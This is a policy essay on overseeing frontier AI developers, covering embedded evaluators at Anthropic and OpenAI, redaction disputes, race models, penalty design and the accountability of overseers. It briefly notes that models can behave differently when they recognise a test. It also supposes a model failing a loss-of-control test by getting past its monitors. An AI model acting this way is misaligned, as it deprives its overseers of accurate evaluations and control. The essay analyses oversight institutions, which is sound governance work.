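The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could stay longer than a few days. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), those at Anthropic would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

Anthropic's evaluators started work in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company had admitted six people from METR and could not veto what they published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said the company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

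Evaluators inside a company can see things that a visitor would miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make those decisions. An evaluator who arrives a week before release sees only the final model and the documents the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator might know that managers had dropped a test after an early version failed it.

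Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what outside evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each developer and its evaluators have to negotiate the terms themselves.

### Who decides what the public can read

When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. The 2026 agreements are better. OpenAI could redact the Hugging Face report, but it could not stop METR from describing the scope and terms of its work or from saying whether important information was missing. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

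Anthropic removed much more from a later report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

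Anthropic could not suppress the conclusions, so Boero was right that it had no veto. But readers can't check most of the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important to the report's credibility.

Amodei has said that Anthropic may redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Publishing a method for getting past a model's safeguards could help criminals, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company that reserves such rights to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko, more persuasively, that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial, not technical.

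Frequent redactions for good reasons also make it easier to hide bad news. Suppose 20% of audits find a serious problem, and a company always redacts the evidence when they do. If it never redacts anything else, a redaction reveals the problem. If it also redacts evidence in half of the other audits to protect trade secrets, a third of the redacted reports contain a serious problem:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

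If the company redacts evidence in 90% of the other audits, the share falls to 22%, barely above the 20% readers would have assumed anyway. An auditor therefore needs the right to say whether its conclusions depend on something the company removed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from conversations with staff, which can be risky, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

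Korbak says OpenAI gave the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the firing, in person but not in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's written response: "Talking to METR was my job." The stated reason for firing Wang was opening an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted that access for recruiting and had not removed it when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

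OpenAI disputes this. It says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

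Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might share information with an auditor in good faith and still break a company rule. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use the case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may tell an auditor as little as possible. A written agreement on what staff may discuss, with a named person to settle doubtful cases, would protect honest employees and make it easier for a company to show that someone had broken the rules.

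### Immature tests and fast releases

Full access would not guarantee a clear answer. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which few organisations could afford.

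Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and evaluators have no reliable solution. Access alone won't fix these problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who wants expert evaluators and repeatable tests in addition to access.

Findings also go out of date quickly. If a developer releases a new model every two months and a six-week audit starts on the day of release, the audit's findings will describe the newest model for less than three weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that even without a new model, changes to the software or to how people use it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

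They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, investigate after a major release or incident, and use automatic monitoring for software that changes daily. They would not have to start again with every update, but they would need the kind of continuous access that developers have been slowest to give.

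### Remedies and their limits

A legal right of access would free auditors from depending on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers engage at least one qualified evaluator, and that governments and industry make sure evaluators have "sufficient access". In a second essay, Amodei suggested writing embedded evaluators into federal law. But "sufficient" is open to interpretation. Illinois already lets auditors see whatever is reasonably necessary, and a developer could spend months disputing what that covers.

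Kalkar and colleagues' arbitration authority could settle such disputes if it worked fast. If it took a month to rule and models changed every two months, a developer could use up half a model's time on the market by objecting. An arbiter also can't order a company to hand over records that the auditor doesn't know about. Interviews and whistleblower protections are better ways to find them.

Kalkar and colleagues want to let auditors find that the evidence is insufficient. This finding helps only if the regulator requires a model to pass before release, so that withholding records gains the developer nothing. If the regulator blocks only models that fail, a developer with a dangerous model can withhold records and release it anyway. Auditors might also use this finding to avoid a quarrel, so they should have to say what was missing and who refused to provide it.

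Like Kalkar and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a shorter or redacted report and give the full text to a few readers. Brundage and colleagues would give it to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. This protects secrets without leaving the company as the only reader. But a regulator under political pressure might ignore the full version, and the public wouldn't know what the regulator had ignored. Giving the full version to regulators in two countries would help, if the developer and both governments agreed.

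A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust the AI.

Security clearances would let some auditors read classified material, but they would also give the government power over those auditors. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump also ordered clearances suspended at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. An auditor whose business needs clearances would have reason to fear the same treatment if it reported that a model the government wanted was unsafe. The government would find it harder to shut out a whole team if only some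 members needed clearance.

### When embedded evaluators help

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators station inside banks. The comparison supports the idea but also shows its dangers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim found that supervisors often deferred to the banks, and one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy, but the New York Fed denied this.

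Chiodo expects the same to happen at AI companies, where evaluators will get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and make friends they find hard to criticise. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close from the start. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

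Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. This is a more serious problem than the friendships, because rotating staff can limit friendships but can't stop the company from expelling the whole team.

Who pays the auditor also matters. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also sells services that help companies use Anthropic's models, and a damaging report could hurt those sales.

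Embedding makes a finding more credible when the main obstacle is that outsiders can't see what happened. An embedded team can confirm that a company ran a test, kept an unsafe model off its internal network or told its board about an incident. Embedding reduces honest mistakes on these questions of fact, and a second auditor can check the answers in the records. Embedding is riskier for judgements, such as whether a danger is acceptable, because it can raise the chance of capture. An evaluator who shares the company's outlook may reach the company's answer without noticing.

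The best use of embedded evaluators is therefore to gather evidence for someone else to judge. A separate team that has never worked inside the company could review their full report. The evaluators could move to another developer after a year or two and be paid from a common fund. A law could stop the company from expelling them without an outside body's consent. The first embedded teams will probably learn much more than earlier auditors did, but the promises of September 2026 contain few of these protections, so outsiders will have limited means of checking the teams' judgement.

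If a model failed a loss-of-control test, an embedded team of evaluators would probably know within days. The company could claim that publishing the details would endanger security, and it might be right, since a description of how the model got past its monitors could help an attacker. The evaluators' contract with the company could guarantee their right to publish one sentence identifying which required test the model failed, which would tell an attacker very little. But if the government classified the result, the evaluators could be prosecuted for publishing even that sentence, whatever the contract allowed.

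## Whether oversight would deter unsafe racing

An unfavourable finding restrains a developer only if the developer expects to lose more by ignoring the finding than it would gain by racing. A developer or government that thinks very powerful AI is close may expect enormous gains.

### Why developers and states race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.75, its AI has a 75% chance of working and a 25% chance of causing a disaster.

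The risk a team will take depends partly on its *enmity* towards the others, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the two effects balance at a safety level of

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

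where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible skill. If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. With five such teams the level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.5.

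| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Only their own skill | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone's skill | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

The risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. This result is awkward for supporters of oversight, which relies on auditors and inspectors whose job is to produce information.

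Governments may accept high risks for similar reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Racing would also make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research. It would probably encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks.

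### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Later models are more encouraging. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners on safety if they learn they are nearly level. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

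The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

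Whether companies race depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both companies race if the risk measure is below 0.5. Above 1, restraint is a stable outcome, but racing at every opportunity is not. Between those values, either of the two is stable. Both companies would earn more if both held back, but neither can bring this about alone. With the risk at 0.9, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that keeps racing, so even a modest penalty for racing could change the leader's decision.

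Restraint lasts in this model because each company knows that cheating would restart the race. That threat is weaker if companies can hide their best models, because a cheating company can build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest delay in discovering cheating that still supports restraint. The less companies fear a disaster, the shorter that delay must be. With the same figures for profits and safety research, and a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety, the longest delay is 0.61 units of time (the units are arbitrary) if the risk is 0.9, but only 0.09 if the risk is 0.6.

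The old and new results are compatible because they concern different information. A company can become reckless when it learns that a rival is nearly level, but it can safely show restraint when it learns that the rival is keeping its promises. An overseer should therefore report quickly whether each developer is obeying the rules, and reveal as little as possible about how close the race is. It can't fully separate the two, since reporting that a model failed a safety test for hacking also reveals that the model can hack.

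Some recent models are more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This can happen when a disaster would hurt everyone regardless of who caused it. If a developer expects its rival to go ahead anyway, waiting does little to protect it and gives up the chance to win. Fear of disaster can't replace oversight, because a developer will hold back only if it also believes that its restraint will change what others do.

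*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profits, harm that falls on other people, and the contest for the prize. Making a developer pay for the harm it causes addresses only the second part. A rule that slows every competitor equally does more to reduce the incentive created by the contest.

### When a penalty is large enough

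Economists since Gary Becker in 1968 have described deterrence with a simple condition. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × chance that someone imposes the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by using an unsafe model. The table shows how large the penalty must be.

| Chance of detection | Chance of a penalty after detection | The two multiplied | Penalty must exceed |
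|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | $50 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | $27.8 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | $25 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | $13.9 billion |

Better inspection and firmer enforcement both help, and together they help much more. Existing penalties are far too small for this example. A fine of $13.9 billion would be about 28% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year, whereas the EU's maximum is 3%. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had proposed civil penalties tied to global revenue that would increase with each violation. Whether these penalties would deter a leading developer depends on the percentage of revenue they take.

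If authorities can stop the model, a developer they catch early also loses the gain, so the required penalty falls by $10 billion in every row, to $3.9 billion in the last. Anthropic has also proposed that governments be able to block dangerous deployments, which in this example would help more than doubling the EU's fine would.

The condition leaves out that a developer may discount a penalty that would arrive years later, and that it can't pay more than the company is worth. If its managers think winning the race would make them permanently dominant, no fine may be large enough. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have also found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. If companies behave similarly, a reliable moderate penalty would deter them more than an enormous one that nobody expects.

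### Why good inspection can't make up for capture

A captured regulator may let its inspectors do excellent work, then accept a weak excuse, grant an exception or postpone the penalty indefinitely. Capture therefore reduces the chance that a detected violation is penalized, even when the chance of detection is high.

Suppose inspectors detect 90% of violations and an honest regulator would punish 80% of those. If there is a 75% chance that the regulator is captured and will do nothing, the chance of a penalty after detection falls to 20%. To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed about $56 billion, more than in the example with much poorer inspectors. Even perfect inspection would reduce this only to $50 billion.

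A developer also cares about how the regulator will treat its own case, not how often the regulator punishes companies on average. A regulator might punish nine small companies but excuse the one whose model the army wants. Its enforcement record would look good, but it would do least to deter unsafe racing where the stakes were highest.

Arms control provides examples of both kinds of failure. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors, and that only defectors exposed the programme. A breach of New START, the US-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, was much easier to detect. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and the US formally accused it of violating the treaty the following January. Russia responded by suspending its participation. No higher body could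 penalise it, and the main American response the paper describes was to revoke Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries still said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, perhaps because each knew the other could build more.

### What penalties through trade have achieved

Countries can impose trade penalties without a world court because each controls its own market. The best-studied example is the grey list of countries with weak rules on money laundering, which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) compiles from its members' evaluations. Banks and investors may avoid a listed country even if no government orders them to.

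Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. For a country with a GDP of $500 billion, that would be $38 billion. If the government expected the listing, a reduction of that size would be enough to matter in the example of the $10 billion gain.

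Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined international bank payments and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but sent as many as before. Robert Kudrle found no consistent effect when international bodies blacklisted tax havens. The studies measure different things, and the effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries are often listed when they already have problems that worry investors. Listing may also have little effect on a rich financial centre. Foreign direct investment in the United Arab Emirates rose in 2022, the year the country was put on the grey list.

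There is better evidence that listing changes laws. Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to adopt the required laws against financing terrorism. But listing requires agreement among governments. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, yet for at least two years afterwards it did not put Russia on either of its lists, despite Ukraine's requests.

Port inspections avoid this problem, because one country can act alone. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ports can ban repeat offenders. Each day in port costs the owner money, so detention penalizes the owner immediately, wherever the ship is registered.

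Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied 4,080 inspections by Swedish authorities between 1996 and 2001 and found 63% fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since owners eventually repair ships and an unusually bad result often precedes a more normal one. Cariou and Wolff also found that owners of ships with poor records were more likely to register them in a different country. Owners can escape strict inspections completely by avoiding the ports that carry them out, as many of the old tankers that transport Russian oil do.

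AI products need foreign customers, so any country with a large market could put pressure on a developer by refusing a model that had failed a safety test, without waiting for the developer's home government to act. Such a refusal would not affect a model that an intelligence agency uses only at home.

### Chips as a penalty

Cutting off the supply of advanced chips would hurt even a developer with no foreign customers. The supply is unusually easy to control. According to Belfield, each item on an international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments could use the same penalty at home by letting a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if it obeys safety rules.

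Chip controls have a gap if a company can rent computing power abroad. Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The US has tried to close this gap by requiring licences, since 19 November 2026, for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

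The potential penalty is substantial. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

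The threat to cut off chip supplies will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that Huawei's latest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. A cut-off therefore seems more likely to slow Chinese developers than to stop them.

The US already restricts chip exports to China, no matter how carefully Chinese developers behave. A penalty deters cheating only if a country can avoid it by complying, so these controls give China little reason to make its models safer. To use chips as an incentive, the US would have to promise China more chips in return for verified restraint. Amodei instead wants to combine safety talks with strict export controls, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

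Even if the US made such a promise, China might not believe it, because the US government controls the chips and competes in the same race. Suppose losing access to the chips would cost a country $50 billion, and a country that cheats has a 72% chance of losing it. If complying countries always keep their access, cheating costs $36 billion on average. But if the US also cuts off complying countries 60% of the time to hold back a competitor, compliance costs $30 billion on average, and cheating costs only $6 billion more. That is less than the $10 billion gain from cheating, so the penalty no longer deters it.

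A fairer system would let several countries decide together when to cut off supplies. They have some power to do this, since Taiwan makes most of the best chips and a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for producing them. But Taiwan relies on the US for its defence, so it would be reluctant to punish an American developer.

Chip controls can still reduce risk without deterring anyone. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that lags far behind, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A large American lead might therefore make China less likely to gamble, and give American developers time to slow down. The extra time helps only if they use it for safety. Intense hostility could also make even a lagging state take the risk.

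### Measures to slow the whole race

Rules about speed address the race directly, because no developer falls behind by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. On 28 July 2026, Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They said every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI.

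The letter was valuable partly because it let each company see how many people at the others wanted restraint, though it did not commit anyone to a particular speed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said this common knowledge was a reason for signing, and wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published another letter urging developers to negotiate a joint plan for pacing AI that third parties could verify.

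Amodei's November plan rejects a general pause but would give the government legal power to block dangerous training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that this power would cover models that a company intended to use only internally. In September, Amodei had considered limiting the computation that companies use to improve capabilities. He now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards developers for making their models safer. However, this approach would give officials more room to favour a company than a numerical limit would.

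The plan also includes a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that AI might need six more generations of improvement to become extremely dangerous. A 14-day delay for each generation would add at most 84 days, whereas a delay of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. But Anthropic's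 rule covers only research to improve capabilities, so safety researchers could use the newest model first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

Anthropic's short wait shows why a voluntary limit is weak, since a company that waits 90 days alone gives its competitors three months. That is a good reason to want a law. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, and the company says it paused training its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that they named no waiting period or role for government. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a bill would still need the president's signature.

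A state might act sooner. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian bill from December 2026 that would limit the share of computing power a developer spends on frontier research and require a delay before new models help with that research. It would apply only to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year, which largely answers the complaint that pacing rules would crush small companies. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral, but the $1 billion minimum is a clear improvement on one based only on computation.

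Compliance with a waiting period is easier to judge than a model's safety, but outsiders can't see whether a company is complying. An inspector would need to know when training ended and which models had helped with later research. Embedded evaluators could check both from internal records, and monitoring hardware might eventually do the same for a foreign rival.

### When a government backs the developer

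If the home government wants to use a model that has failed a loss-of-control test, the gain from cheating includes any military or intelligence advantage as well as the developer's profits. The government can also reduce the chance of a penalty at home almost to zero. Deterrence then depends on what people outside that government can find out and do.

| Design | Chance that outsiders find out | Chance that they act | Size of the penalty |
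|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying states | Low, because the home regulator holds the evidence | Reasonable against a small state, low against the US or China | Large, if members close their markets and withhold chips |
| Treaty inspectorate | High at monitored sites, low at secret ones | Low through the Security Council, higher if the rival can respond alone | Potentially very large, because the rival may start racing again |
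| Licensed auditors | High only if auditors can publish | Low at home, higher among foreign regulators | Moderate, mainly lost sales abroad |
| Industry body | Moderate, if it tests the model itself | Low, especially if its members want government contracts | Small, unless members have deposited money they could lose |

Certification alone could deter a small country that depends on foreign chips and customers. Mehta's safety buffers would deter it less, because its own government's agency would enforce them.

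Licensed auditors might deter a US developer with large foreign sales even if American regulators did nothing. Suppose foreign regulators had a 90% chance of learning about a failed test and, if they did, a 50% chance of imposing restrictions that cost the developer $20 billion. The expected loss would be $9 billion, close to the $10 billion gain. If the US government kept the result secret and the chance of discovery fell to 30%, the expected loss would be only $3 billion. An auditor's right to publish a failed test can therefore matter more than the fine set by the law requiring the audit.

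Losing foreign sales or a certificate may not matter much to the US or China if it expects a decisive advantage. The most serious penalty available is then the threat that its rival will also stop holding back, which the rival can do without anyone's permission. But doing so makes everyone less safe, and a false alarm could end the agreement. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both sides race forever after a single violation. A treaty could instead let the injured country exceed the limits for a fixed period, then return to them once inspectors confirmed that the other side had stopped using the offending AI model.

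## Who can overrule the overseer

An overseer with the power to penalise developers can also do harm. It might block a safe model to help a competitor, leak a company's secrets, or approve a dangerous model because a minister wants it. Someone has to be able to correct it without becoming a new route to capture.

### What accountability requires

People often call an institution accountable when they mean only that it is open or well run. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), uses a narrower definition. An overseer is accountable if it answers to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, under three conditions:

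- The forum can find out what the overseer did.
- The overseer has to justify its conduct and answer the forum's questions.
- The overseer may face consequences if the forum decides that it acted badly.

By this definition, a regulator that publishes its test results without having to answer anyone's questions is transparent but not accountable. Accountability concerns what the overseer has already done, so consulting the public beforehand doesn't count either. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish an agency, but they can embarrass it or give parliament a reason to act.

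Dividing oversight among several bodies can make accountability harder. If a dangerous model gets through, the regulator can blame the auditor, and the auditor can blame whoever wrote the test. Bovens describes a similar problem inside large organisations, where so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible. The body holding them to account can assign responsibility to the whole organisation, to its head, to all its members, or to each person according to what they did. The last option is the fairest, but it requires good records of who decided what.

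### Why independence can get in the way

Many protections against capture also weaken accountability. Suppose an AI inspectorate has its own income, secret evidence and a head whom no government can dismiss. Governments would struggle to capture it, but also to correct it if it became careless or corrupt.

UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in the US, the courts dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. The UN did not apologise for its role until 2016. International organisations have immunity for a good reason, which is to stop governments from controlling them through national courts. An international AI inspectorate would probably need immunity for the same reason, so people it harmed could also have their cases dismissed.

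Busuioc argues in *Accountability, Control and Independence* that independence conflicts with control but not with accountability. For example, a parliament can question a central bank about its past interest rate decisions without being able to set rates itself. Scholten likewise argues that independence doesn't cause the accountability problems of public agencies. Busuioc also found, from interviews with senior officials, that some EU agencies had much less freedom in practice than their legal rules gave them.

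The distinction works better for asking questions than for imposing consequences. If a parliament can cut an overseer's budget after an unpopular decision, the overseer has a reason to avoid making another. Legislators can reduce this problem by choosing which kind of independence to protect. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, separates an agency's freedom to make decisions from the independence of the people who make them. A government could therefore help choose the head of an AI agency but have no say in individual cases.

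### Rost's comparison of six systems

In April 2026, Rost compared six oversight systems by asking the same six questions about each. Rost used written criteria to rate each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Two of the systems were American courts' use of sentencing algorithms and US regulation of medical devices that contain AI. The table gives the ratings for the other four.

| Criterion | Question | IAEA | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
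|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people get reasons for decisions that they could reasonably accept? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Do the three conditions for accountability hold? | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or stop the activity? | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions? | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
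| Subsidiarity | Does the lowest level that can do the job have the authority? | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Would the system survive the failure of one part? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The IAEA scores well on accountability because its inspectors can measure nuclear material, but worse on corrigibility because countries can leave the treaty and powerful ones can veto penalties. The UK institute publishes much of its work, but it can't make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. The EU AI Act has the strongest democratic basis of the six systems, but it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves, and many member states were late to appoint regulators. Voluntary commitments fail on four criteria because developers write the rules, judge their own compliance and decide what to do about the results.

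The accountability ratings don't all measure the same thing. The IAEA's rating mainly reflects how well the agency holds countries to account, whereas the UK institute's rating also reflects how well Parliament can scrutinise the institute. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that anyone can correct the overseer. The ratings of voluntary commitments date from before Anthropic let in outside evaluators in October.

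Rost was the only rater, and acknowledges that another rater could reasonably rate the EU's resilience lower because most of its new bodies are untested. The comparison also can't separate the effects of weak design from the difficulty of overseeing very capable AI. Voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and have the weakest institutions, so either could explain their poor ratings. Medical device regulation has only one rating below adequate, while sentencing algorithms have three, even though the algorithms are simpler. This suggests good design helps, at least with today's medical devices.

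Rost points out that a regulator can order a company to shut down an AI system without understanding how it works. Judging whether the order was justified takes more knowledge. Courts and parliaments may therefore be better at correcting an overseer's procedures than its technical judgement.

### Seven checks and how to abuse them

**Judicial review** restrains regulators and other officials who break the law. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a sentencing algorithm whose maker kept its method secret. The judges couldn't examine the method, but they ruled that the algorithm must not determine a sentence and required written warnings about its limitations. But court cases can take a long time. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and the EU's highest court confirmed the cancellation of that fine only in 2024. Even a developer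 with a weak case could use the courts to postpone a penalty for years.

Appeals let specialists correct a regulator's mistakes without a full court case. For example, a company can appeal to a special board if the European Chemicals Agency orders it to test a substance, and the appeal suspends the order. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep a dangerous model running just by filing an appeal. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a short emergency stop that takes effect before a fast appeal is heard. Only a separate independent body could extend the stop.

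**Fixed terms and limits on removal** restrain the government that appoints an overseer. In 2019 the EU's highest court overturned Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor during a bribery investigation, because Latvia had not provided enough evidence. The same protection could help a captured official stay in office during a legal dispute over the evidence, though a fixed term ensures that the official eventually leaves.

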